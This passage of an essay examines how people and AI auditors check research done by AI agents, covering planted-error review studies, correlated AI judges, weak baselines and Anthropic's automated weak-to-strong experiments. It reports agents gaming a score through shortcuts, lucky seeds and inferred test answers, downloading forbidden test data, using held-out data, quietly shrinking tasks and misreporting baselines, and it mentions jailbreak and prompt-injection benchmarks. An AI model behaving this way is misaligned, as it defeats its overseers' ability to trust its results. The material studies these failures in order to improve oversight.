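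The trials tested short courses for people who already reviewed papers. They show that qualified reviewers miss most serious errors and that a short course helps only a little. The trials didn't compare experienced researchers with people who had never run a study, so the results don't imply that expertise is useless for finding errors.

### Eight reviewers and an audit agent

A person checking an agent's study has more to go on than a journal reviewer, because the code and the research trace are usually available, but they are hard to read. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, describe a research system that tests one hypothesis after another, keeps a full trace and comes with an audit agent. They ran a small study with planted errors to test whether the audit agent helps people catch them.

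The researchers started with a paper that AI agents had written about one of the system's projects, an attempt to predict how mutations change the way proteins work. A language model proposed 75 changes to the paper that would misrepresent what the code or logs contained. The researchers removed the easy ones, the duplicates and those that nobody could reasonably find in the time allowed, which left 36. They recruited eight reviewers, split them at random into two groups of four, and gave each person an hour.

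One group had the paper and the code. Its members could search the code for keywords but couldn't use any AI tools. They reported 21 findings, one of which matched a planted error. The other group also had the trace and an audit agent. Its members reported 33 findings, 14 of which matched planted errors. Reviewers with the audit agent found an average of 3.5 different planted errors each, compared with 0.25 for reviewers without it.

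Queen and colleagues describe this as a 14-fold improvement, but that number depends on a single match. If the reviewers without AI had found one more error, the ratio would have been seven. With so few people, random assignment also protects less against groups of unequal skill. The chance that the four best reviewers all end up in a given group is 1 in 70, and milder imbalances are much more likely. The scoring seems sound. A language model with no information about group assignments matched the findings to the planted errors five times and gave the same result each time for 53 of the 54 findings. The researchers settled the doubtful cases by hand.

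A more serious problem is that the audit group had both an AI system and the trace, while the other group had neither. Some of the planted errors may have been much easier to confirm in the logs than in the code. To separate the two effects, the experimenters would have needed a group with the trace but no AI, and another with AI but no trace. They also didn't have the audit agent review this paper on its own. It might have found as many errors as the people using it, or more, so the trial can't show what the people added.

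Even with help, the reviewers missed about nine in ten of the 36 errors. This suggests that an hour with an audit agent is far from a complete check, though the result isn't comparable with the *BMJ* figures because the paper had far more errors and the researchers had removed the easy ones. The findings that matched none of the 36 errors weren't necessarily false alarms, because a paper written by agents can contain other errors.

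Two of the sessions show how reviewers contributed to the agent's checks. In one, the audit agent claimed that a statistic in the paper was inconsistent. The reviewer doubted this and pointed to a figure that supported the paper, and the agent recognised that it had confused two quantities and withdrew the claim. In the other, the reviewer asked for an audit of the methods, which found that the code used a different numerical precision from the one stated in the paper.

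Audit agents also caught a real error in the protein project, where the research agent had downloaded test data despite instructions not to. An audit agent traced some stored predictions back to the download and identified the round in which it happened. The researchers restored an earlier state of the project, tightened the restrictions and reran the later rounds.

### Checking a report against its record

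Queen and colleagues ran a second test without human reviewers. They took 50 claims from the final report of a project on classifying stars and corrupted 25 of them, for example by changing a number, exaggerating an effect, deleting a caveat or describing a validation step that never happened. An AI auditor then labelled every claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. They repeated this with five different selections of claims to corrupt.

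They scored the auditor with a measure called F1, which combines two rates. Precision, *P*, is the share of the flagged claims that really were false. Recall, *R*, is the share of the false claims that the auditor flagged. The score is

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

It reaches 1 only if the auditor flags every false claim and nothing else, and it is low if either rate is low.

The auditor's F1 score was 0.965 with the research trace and 0.268 with only the report. An auditor that correctly flagged four of the 25 false claims and nothing else would score 0.28. Flagging all 50 claims without reading them would score 0.67, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. An auditor can score below that without being worse than useless, because only the label "misrepresented" counted as a detection, and answering "uncertain" when it couldn't tell earned no credit. A competent change to a number often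 leaves no sign in the report itself, and a human reader would have the same difficulty.

Auditors also did less well on the traces of two other research systems, whose layout made the evidence harder to find. One of these systems had used the same validation data to choose its model and to evaluate it at the end, so the final score was not a held-out test. A warning about this had been deleted from the report. All three auditors missed the deletion, although the evidence was still in the trace, scattered over separate experiments.

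The score of 0.965 measures only whether a report agrees with the record of the work. A study can match its record and still be wrong. In a genetics project, DiscoveryAgent had to identify paralogs, which are genes descended from copies of the same ancestral gene. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so all genes starting with "CD" counted as one family. A report that described this procedure accurately would pass a comparison with the code. An audit later exposed the mistake, but someone had to know or ask whether the grouping made biological sense. Similarly, in the sycophancy study, the trace would fully support the claim that the model gave way less often, however badly the measure was chosen.

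### A hundred planted errors

AI systems also review papers without access to any trace. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and to two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, found 71 errors, and the weakest, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, found 30. All eleven systems and settings together found 93. Litvak cites a study in which another group planted errors in papers from eight fields and the best system found 71.6% of them.

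Litvak's first errors were so basic that the models found nearly all of them. To make the test harder, he began deleting passages as well as changing them. For instance, he cut a sentence explaining how one study calculated its main outcome. Without that sentence, a reader can't judge whether the outcome means what the paper claims.

All seven errors that no system found were omissions of this kind. In one paper, Litvak removed the preregistration disclosures and the statement that the paper reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without them, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the ones that worked. None of the systems raised this possibility. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have asked about it. That sounds plausible, but he didn't give the altered papers to human reviewers, and the *BMJ* results are a reason not to assume they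 would have asked.

Running different models caught additional errors, while running the same model three times did not. Even so, the systems often missed the same errors, and all eleven missed seven of the hundred. If they had missed errors independently, each at its own rate, the chance of all eleven missing a particular error would have been about 1 in 6,500, and together they would probably have caught all hundred.

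One of the commercial tools, Refine.ink, found only 57 errors and cost around $50 per paper, compared with $0.30 for GPT-5.5. Four other systems also found more errors than Refine.ink, but each found fewer that the best model had missed. The best model had already found most of the extra errors they caught.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, to catch its 71 errors, and nobody checked whether the other comments were right. Some of them may well have been, since the original papers had flaws too. The eleven systems together made more than 3,600 comments, which a researcher would have to sort through to find the 93 errors. Litvak also used a language model to match comments to errors and checked only a sample of its decisions himself.

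### What AI reviewers get wrong about real papers

Someone who knows the field has to read an AI reviewer's comments to find out how many are useful. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The journals' reviewers wrote some of the criticisms, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the rest. The models could also read the papers' code and supplementary files.

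The scientists judged 92.3% of the criticisms by each paper's best human reviewer to be correct. The rate was between 82% and 86% for the three AI reviewers and 79% for the weakest human reviewer. But the AI reviewers' criticisms were more often important. The scientists judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and backed by enough evidence, compared with 48.2% of the best human reviewer's.

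Many of the bad criticisms would be hard for an outsider to recognise. AI reviewers can report omissions that don't exist, as well as overlook real ones. Claude, for example, complained that a paper on air pollution had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, although the paper's methods section described a calibration procedure for that bias. The scientists commented on this kind of mistake 37 times. GPT-5.2 asked a team of particle physicists at CERN to publish technical details that groups there normally keep internal. The request was reasonable by general standards of openness, and only someone who knows the field's customs would see that it was out of place.

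Kim and colleagues then compared the criticisms that each reviewer raised. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper in 21% of the possible pairings, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. A human reviewer raised only about 26% of another human reviewer's points, and an AI reviewer raised about 27% of them. About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in any human review, and 82% of these were correct. AI reviewers were also more likely than human reviewers to read the submitted code.

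The three AI reviewers together covered 59% of the human criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported, so only people made the other 41% or so. That share is the most useful number for deciding what people should still do, but it probably overstates what they add, because the instructions limited each AI reviewer to five criticisms per paper. In a later test with GPT-5.4, raising the limit from five to fifteen increased its coverage of good human criticisms from 27% to 42%. The models are also several releases old. No complete list of the flaws in these papers exists, so people and AI may both have missed many of them.

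### When several AI systems agree

A team that can't check everything might ask several AI systems for a verdict and trust them when they agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence if they make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority label as the right answer.

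Kohli used a standard formula to work out how many independent judges the panel was worth:

*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*).

Here *k* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine if their errors are unrelated (*ρ* = 0) and as one if they always err together (*ρ* = 1). Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391, so nine judges count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps, because the formula never rises above 1/*ρ*, which is about 2.6 here.

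All nine models agreed on 319 pairs, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, about one in 5,000 unanimous verdicts would have been wrong. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, so adding the other eight models barely improved accuracy. Using models from different companies made little difference, and asking them to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Difficult or ambiguous sentences explain only part of this overlap in errors. Even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to 2.67 independent judges.

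Newer models are more accurate, but agreement between them isn't stronger evidence. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers to a question. GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as expected by chance.

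Hossain and colleagues also tried adding weaker models. The mistakes of smaller, openly available models were barely correlated with those of the strongest models (0.07). Adding five small models to a panel of six strong ones doubled its effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. This was still below the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok reached by themselves. A less accurate checker can add information if its mistakes are different, but giving it an equal vote may waste that information. The same could be true of a human reviewer working with AI systems.

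These results seem to clash with Litvak's, since his combined systems found many more errors than the best one alone. The results differ partly because he combined the systems' lists instead of holding a vote, so an error counted as found even if only one system reported it. In a vote, eight judges who miss a problem outvote the one who notices it. Teams that use several AI reviewers should therefore follow up objections that only one of them raises, even though this takes more time. Kohli also warns that models' errors may be either more or less similar in open-ended reviewing than in choosing one of a few labels.

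Kohli counts a model as wrong whenever it disagrees with most people, but the people can be wrong. This happened with *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026), a set of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra gave the right final answer to 49 of them, but several of its answers were at first marked wrong because of errors in the human solutions. Somebody therefore has to work through the problem again when a strong model disagrees with a human answer key.

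### How much a human check adds

Suppose a study contains 100 errors and an AI checker catches 71 of them, as Litvak's best system did. If a person then checks the same study, the number of errors left depends on how many of the other 29 the person finds, and only indirectly on how many they find in total.

| What the person finds | Errors left after both checks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 29 |
| 30 errors, all of which the AI checker also found | 29 |
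| 30% of the errors, independently of the AI checker | about 20 |
| 10 errors, all of which the AI checker missed | 19 |

A reviewer who finds ten errors that the AI checker missed is worth slightly more than one who finds thirty at random. In general, if there are *N* errors, the AI checker catches a share *a* of them, and the person catches a share *m* of the ones it missed, then the number left is

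*N*(1 − *a*)(1 − *m*).

This formula doesn't include the person's overall success rate. A skill is valuable for catching errors that AI checkers miss, so a person could be excellent at finding errors and still add nothing if the AI checkers catch the same ones. Conversely, Refine.ink had a middling score in Litvak's test but made the largest contribution.

None of these studies measures *m*. The *BMJ* trial had no AI checkers, Litvak had no human reviewers, and Queen and colleagues didn't run the audit agent alone on the paper their reviewers read. The small overlap between human and AI criticisms in the *Nature* papers suggests that people do find different things, but a criticism isn't a confirmed error. A simple, direct test would be to plant errors, run the best AI checkers, and score human reviewers only on the errors the checkers miss. Experimenters would need to repeat it as models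 improve, because a new model may catch errors that only people caught before. Litvak has published his altered papers, so someone could try the seven omissions on human reviewers now, though seven errors in psychology papers would be weak evidence about alignment research.

Someone also has to decide which of the AI checker's reports to believe. If a reviewer wrongly dismisses a tenth of its 71 correct reports, about seven errors stay in the study. That offsets most of the gain from an independent check, which would remove about nine of the 29 errors the checker missed. The reviewer who argued with the audit agent over a statistic was right, and the agent backed down. But a sycophantic agent would also back down when the reviewer was wrong, so backing down is weak evidence that the reviewer is right unless the reviewer can follow the agent's reason for it.

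There is much more to check than people have time for, so they also have to choose where to look. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, had groups of agents produce research notes, paper drafts and proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, with fresh agents reviewing every result. Within weeks, the agents had produced so much that the two researchers estimated a full review would take them months. Reviewers in that position should first let AI systems compare the reports with the records, then use the time saved to check for what those systems tend to miss. On present evidence, that means practising how to ask what a study has left out and whether its procedure made sense, more than looking for numbers that don't match. No one has yet shown that people who practise this find the gaps.

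## Choosing the measure and the baseline

An AI agent can write working code and a report that matches the research trace, but its experiment can still show nothing if the measure rewards something other than what the researchers care about, or if the new method was compared only with a weak baseline. An audit agent that compares the report with the trace won't flag either problem, because the two match and the trace has no record of comparisons that nobody ran.

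A checker can look for these problems by asking what a trivial method would score, what the best simple method would score, and what the new method scores on data not used to develop it.

### What a trivial method would score

A trivial method is one that plainly lacks the quality the researchers want to measure. If it scores well, a high score is no evidence of that quality. In the sycophancy study, a model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score if every user in the test is wrong. The researchers can fix this by adding an equal number of questions on which the model starts with a wrong answer and the user corrects it. The score then becomes

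score = ½ × (share of right answers kept) + ½ × (share of wrong answers given up).

The stubborn model now gets ½ × 1 + ½ × 0, or 50%. A model that always gives way also gets 50%, as does one that gives way at random. A researcher can work out these scores without training anything. To do better, a model has to tell good objections from bad ones.

Comparisons with trivial baselines have weakened the evidence for sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for reading a network's internal features. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each list from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a concept the model uses, such as deadlines or kindness. To test a feature, they often have a language model describe it from the texts that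 activate it most, then check how well the description predicts which other texts activate it.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the trained parameters of language models of various sizes with random numbers, then trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations. In many settings, the features scored about as well as those from the trained models, especially when the models were large. The scores do measure something, since they fell to nearly chance level when the researchers fed a trained model random noise instead of words. But Heap and colleagues suspect that even a random network preserves the structure already present in text.

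They did find a difference that the standard scores don't measure. Features from the random networks tended to respond to one word or word fragment. In the trained models, features from later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model intact and compared fully trained autoencoders with ones that were partly random. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well descriptions fitted their features, and the fully trained ones scored 0.90. The partly random ones scored 0.69 at picking out a given concept, compared with 0.72 for the fully trained ones. They scored 0.73 at changing one fact the model states while leaving others alone, and the fully trained ones scored 0.72.

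The baseline was less random than these numbers suggest. The closest matches mostly came from a version whose features could still move up to about 37 degrees from their random starting directions, which leaves plenty of room for learning in a space with 2,304 dimensions. When the researchers froze the directions, the score for changing facts fell to around 0.6. The frozen version still did about as well as the trained one at picking out concepts, so a good score on that particular test is little evidence that the features are real.

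Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen themselves, so they knew which features an autoencoder should find. In the more realistic of two settings, all four autoencoder designs reproduced 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. A researcher who saw only the 71% would have had no reason to suspect that most of the true features were missing. The team criticizes the scores and leaves open whether sparse autoencoders can work.

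### What the best simple method would score

A method can beat every trivial baseline and still be no better than one researchers already had. Researchers often use a model's activations to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts whether a text has some property, such as being a front-page headline. The simplest probes use logistic regression, a standard statistical method. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tests whether probes built on sparse-autoencoder features do better, using 113 datasets and including difficult conditions such as very little training data or wrong labels.

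The comparison measured how much a researcher who already has several ordinary methods gains by adding autoencoder probes. For each dataset, the researcher picks the method that does best on validation data, then reports its score on separate test data. This guards against trying many autoencoders and reporting the one that happened to do well on the test. Adding the probes gave no meaningful improvement on average, and they beat the ordinary methods on only 2.2% of datasets.

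An earlier report had found a slight advantage for sparse autoencoders on a single dataset. Its probes used activations from the whole text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only those from the last word or word fragment. When they switched the autoencoder probes to the whole text, the autoencoders' win rate rose to 19.6%, but the baseline probes still used only the end of the text. When the researchers gave the baseline probes a good way to use the whole text too, the win rate fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent wins had come from the weaker baseline.

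They also corrected some of their own early conclusions. While examining a dataset of human and AI writing, they noticed a sparse autoencoder feature that responded mainly to punctuation. This led them to discover that the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space, so a classifier could separate the two without learning anything about style. The discovery seemed to show the value of sparse autoencoders until they found that logistic regression would have led them to the same flaw. Sparse autoencoders did keep one advantage. On sentences that a grammar dataset had apparently mislabelled, a single feature classified the grammar more accurately than logistic regression did.

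*Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, introduced an algorithm that gets a model to label data without human help by searching for a set of labels that fit together well. They reported that it was competitive with training on human labels, on tasks that included checking mathematics and spotting common misconceptions. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, tested the much cruder method of showing the model a few examples with randomly chosen labels. This closed between 53% and 93% of the gap between giving the model no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones.

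Random labels can help because the examples still show the model the kind of task and the form of an answer. A slightly better method, which reused the model's own predictions as examples and removed contradictions between them, closed 83% to 100% of the gap. The complex algorithm worked, but much simpler methods achieved most of its success on these datasets.

The original prompt also ended with a stray space. These models usually attach a space to the beginning of the next word, so a prompt that ends in one leads them to predict a number. Removing the space improved the simple methods' scores, particularly with randomly labelled examples. The space may also have lowered the complex algorithm's scores, but Shrivastava and colleagues couldn't check because they had trouble reproducing the algorithm and had to use its published scores. A later study from Anthropic includes prompts with no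 examples and prompts with random labels among its baselines.

A baseline can be as simple as a language model that sees only the input text. Some interpretability methods turn a model's activations into a description in words, which is supposed to reveal what the model represents internally. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) compares these methods with a text-only baseline. On the datasets that test for features of the text, the baseline did as well or better, so success on those datasets can't show that the description contains anything beyond what was already in the text.

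### Nine agents and one score

In these cases, people proposed the methods, and others, or sometimes the same people, later supplied the missing comparison. Agents can propose methods far faster, which makes the choice of score more important. The clearest example is an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find better ways of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for future systems that people may have to supervise. The aim is for the strong model to do better than the weak one, even though some of the labels it learns from are wrong.

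The researchers scored each method by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (fully supervised student − weak teacher).

The fully supervised student is the same strong model trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the fully supervised student 80%. A student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher gets 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score.

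This measure includes a useful baseline and a ceiling, but it can still mislead. If a well-written prompt got the strong model to 75% with no teacher, its PGR would be 0.75, and the same score from a training method would not be evidence of learning from a weak teacher. The researchers therefore included a prompting baseline. They also chose two models with a substantial gap between them, because a small gap makes the PGR very sensitive to changes in accuracy. With a ceiling of 62% instead of 80%, a change of one percentage point in the student's accuracy would move the PGR by 0.5 instead of 0.05.

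The agents mainly worked on a dataset in which the model has to pick the better of two chat replies. They could train models, share findings on a forum and send predictions to a server, which returned a PGR score. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, because agents without one soon settled on similar ideas.

Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. In the example above, that would put the student at 64.6%. The nine agents reached a PGR of 0.97, equivalent to 79.4%, in five days. They worked a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000.

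The human score is not a very demanding baseline, because the two researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and check their test scores any number of times. The comparison shows that agents can search a well-defined problem quickly and cheaply. It is much weaker evidence of how they compare with people who have the same freedom and number of hours.

### How the agents gamed the score

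The researchers had tried to make the datasets hard to game. In the coding dataset, they made correct and incorrect solutions equally common at every level of difficulty, so that agents couldn't infer the answer from difficulty alone. The agents found other ways to game the datasets. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and told the student to choose it, which made the teacher irrelevant. On coding problems, agents worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which models were more reliable. Some ran the code to see whether it worked. Others kept retraining with new random seeds and selected the luckiest result, or inferred hidden test answers from the scores the server returned.

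None of the authors had predicted any of this. When they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the experiment, adds that the team detected and disqualified the gamed entries.

Running a program is a good way to find out whether it works, and it counts as reward hacking here only because the researchers wanted to learn about weak supervision. A student that gets its answers by running code doesn't need supervision. The server can't detect this problem, because the predictions are correct. Someone has to remember the purpose of the experiment and check the method against it, even when the score is very good.

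Wen and colleagues remarked that checking the agents' solutions took far less time than proposing them would have. They meant reading finished methods, which were still intelligible and mostly built from familiar ideas. They weren't counting the work of building the datasets, closing loopholes and testing the winning methods elsewhere. They conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations. They also expect harder-to-check ideas to appear eventually if developers reward agents only for results.

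### Data nobody has tuned on

The agents could request scores without limit, so the test set had in effect become part of development. The chat dataset included questions from sources not used for the training questions, but the agents received scores on those too. A held-out test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on it, and in mathematics and coding, shortcuts also worked on the harder questions that the researchers had set aside, because those questions contained the same patterns.

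The researchers therefore applied two of the best methods from the chat dataset to mathematics and coding, adjusting only their settings. The better one got a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter still about twice the human baseline. The other got 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on coding. It relied heavily on what the strong model could already do without training, which was much less on coding.

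The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. The improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that they drew out the model's existing knowledge in too simple a way, and they tested only one idea, so this isn't strong evidence that the approach fails at scale. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but in the full report it is only one of the best, with a PGR of 0.78, well below the winner's 0.97. Nobody has reported how the winner would do on Sonnet 4.

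The agents did recover 97% of the gap, but someone who knew only that figure would have a poor idea of what to expect from the next model. The agents had found something real about two small models and a certain kind of data. How far it extends depends on features of the new setting that the score doesn't measure.

### Ten failures and several benchmarks

Anthropic's August 2026 follow-up on ten alignment failures, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, dealt with some of these problems. The agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, and they never saw the test questions. For each failure, the researchers combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores and takes the *n*th root. A method that closes 80% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third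 would get 53% with an ordinary average but zero with a geometric mean.

On all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the model on a benchmark they had not been told about. To test whether the variety of benchmarks caused this, the researchers had one team work on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing. The team's top method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other, widening the gap by 11.9%.

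They repeated this with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests. Three teams each worked on a different benchmark, and again almost none of the gains carried over. The trivial method here is to refuse everything. On two of the benchmarks, methods that failed a separate check for refusing harmless requests closed 80.1% and 95.2% of the gap, while those that passed closed only 28.6% and 43.1%. In the worst case, a model answered just 6% of harmless requests. Without that check, the leaderboard would have favoured nearly useless models.

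The researchers also rejected methods that damaged a model's general abilities, but this test was fairly weak. Anthropic describes the fixes as not degrading capabilities, but in the full report, instruction-following scores fell on all ten failures, by between 9.5 and 12 points on five of them. Because the check used only 200 test prompts, it wouldn't reject a method until scores dropped by roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but can't certify that abilities are unchanged.

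Beyond some point, a higher score also stopped indicating much improvement. The researchers chose methods from different places on the deception and prompt injection leaderboards and tested the resulting models with Petri, a tool in which one AI system invents scenarios and converses with the model under test. On deception, where lower ratings are better, the untrained model got 7.5, a method near the middle of the leaderboard got 5.4 and the winner got 5.7. Results for prompt injection were similar. This is only suggestive because they tested just four methods per failure, but the agents may have spent much of their effort on gains that a different test would not detect.

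The comparison with people needs care for the same reason as in the earlier experiment. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours per idea and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' number was the best of about 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards. The comparison also depends on which human result one chooses. On deception, Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%, but the human figure is an average over six people's methods. The agents' method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

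The monitors found less cheating than in April, confirming it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Of those, 26 involved running the same model again in the hope of getting a better score by chance. No such attempt became the method that the researchers reported.

### What agents can run and what people still have to decide

Once someone has named a baseline, agents can do most of the remaining work. They can implement it, try many settings, give it as many attempts as the new method, and repeat the comparison on other models. Kantamneni and colleagues recommend putting equal effort into the baseline and the new method, which used to take people a lot of tedious work but now takes little.

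Newer agents also report baselines more honestly. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents each write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, with the original scientists setting the direction and the conditions for success. Of the 135 resulting papers, 15 misreported baseline results, and 12 of those came from three open-weight models. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 didn't misreport any. (GPT-6 Astra also did the grading, so its own results deserve some caution.)

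The agents were less reliable at keeping to a demanding test. All nine used held-out data during development in at least one paper, and they did so in 23 papers in total. The researchers read 64 of the runs and found 21 in which the agent had reduced the task without permission, for example by substituting an easier comparison. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, even though the agents had those conditions from the start. In this benchmark, people had already decided what would count as success.

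In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left that work to the agents. They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, gave an agent six days and several thousand dollars for each, and asked the original authors to review the results. The agents did all the engineering without help. They also proposed hypotheses close to the human authors', but then rejected them using small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the negative results as findings. Both reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

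AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same problems during the project, but the agents added caveats and kept the same design. The human reviewers may have been harsh, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own preferred approach to the question. Two papers are also a small sample. Still, a repeat of one project with a different model produced nearly all the same failures.

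An older test, *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), gives a more precise example of a missing comparison. Agents had to rediscover published findings, including one about racial bias in a language model's medical predictions. The original researchers had removed every indication of race from patients' notes, then added back a single label and checked whether the predictions changed. All four agents skipped the first step and added labels to notes that still contained clues about the patient's background. Their experiments ran, but no one could attribute a difference between the predictions, or the lack of one, to the label. These agents date from August 2025, and current ones may well get this example right.

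*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can release all its code and results without showing that the experiment could have proved its hypothesis wrong. Agents may also favour tests that are easy to pass. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), an automated research system with access to the best published scores for various benchmarks tended to choose benchmarks where those scores were already high. It is safer if an agent doesn't choose the tests for its own method.

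People aren't especially reliable at choosing measures and baselines either. Interpretability researchers used scores that random networks could match, and the researchers who ran the weak-to-strong experiment foresaw none of the ways agents would game it. The missing baselines were noticed after others had published their claims, and no planted-error study has measured how often a reviewer notices one before publication. In these cases, the people who noticed knew the methods well enough to think of a simpler explanation for the result.

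In the sycophancy study, an agent can test fifty versions of the one-line instruction against the new training method and run the best on fresh questions. Before it starts, a person should write down which result would make them give up the claim. For example, if the instruction works as well as the training, the training has added nothing. The person should also ask an AI system to suggest further comparisons, but they must be able to judge without its help whether any of the comparisons could count against the claim.

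## Statistical judgement

Even with a fair measure and a strong baseline, a difference between two scores may not be real. In the sycophancy study, the newly trained model might give way less often only because of a lucky run or an easy set of questions. Software can quickly calculate a margin of error from a spreadsheet of results, but the spreadsheet often omits the runs that the agent discarded, and it may not show that fifty of the questions are rewordings of the same five. Without this information, a researcher can get the arithmetic right and still be far too confident in the result.

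### The best of twenty seeds

Suppose the new training method has no effect at all, but an agent trains the model with 20 random seeds and reports the best result. Scores from different seeds scatter around an average, and the standard deviation, *σ*, measures how widely. If the scatter follows a bell curve, the best of *n* runs will typically be about

average score + *c* × *σ*,

where *c* is 1.2 for 5 runs, 1.5 for 10, 1.9 for 20 and 2.5 for 100. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 20 seeds scores nearly 4 points above the average. Anyone who compares it with an ordinary run of the old model will see a gain of nearly 4 points, all of it luck. Every number in the report could be accurate, and some agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment raised their scores this way.

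A spread of 2 points is realistic. *OpenJarvis* (2026), a study of AI systems that run on personal devices, reports standard deviations between seeds of up to 2.3 points, with an average of 1.4. The spread can be much larger on small tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each on mathematics problems, changing only the random seed, which affects the answers a model gives. The standard deviations ranged from 5 to 15 points. Even at 5 points, the best of 20 runs would overstate a model's average score by more than 9 points.

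The obvious check on a search's winner is to run it again with new seeds. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) used two search methods to look for good reward functions. The more sophisticated method's best candidate scored 0.707, and the best from random search scored 0.610. On new seeds, all three finalists from the sophisticated method did worse, and random search came out ahead, 0.632 to 0.596. Lucky seeds during selection could explain the drop, but not why all three random-search finalists improved. The new seeds may have suited some candidates better than others.

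Agents can carry out such reruns themselves. The system in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) first measures how much a fixed baseline varies between seeds. It then reruns its best candidates on seeds not used to find them, and credits a gain only if it clearly exceeds the noise. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a lighter rule, under which a gain of more than two standard deviations counts immediately and a smaller one counts only if a second seed also shows an improvement.

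That lighter rule accepts about a quarter of useless changes if the current best version's recorded score equals its true average, compared with half if every apparent gain counted. A new version that is exactly as good has about a 2% chance of beating the score by more than two standard deviations and a 48% chance of beating it by less, in which case the second run confirms the gain half the time. The rule may be tolerable during a long search, but it is much too lenient for a published claim.

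The right check also depends on the claim. A lucky training run can produce a model that really is less sycophantic, even if the training method doesn't usually help. Researchers need to test the model on new questions to support a claim about that one model, and they also need to repeat the training with new seeds to support a claim about the method.

### What a score of 60% can support

A model's score also depends on which questions happen to be in the test. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* independent questions right, the 95% margin of error is roughly

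1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).
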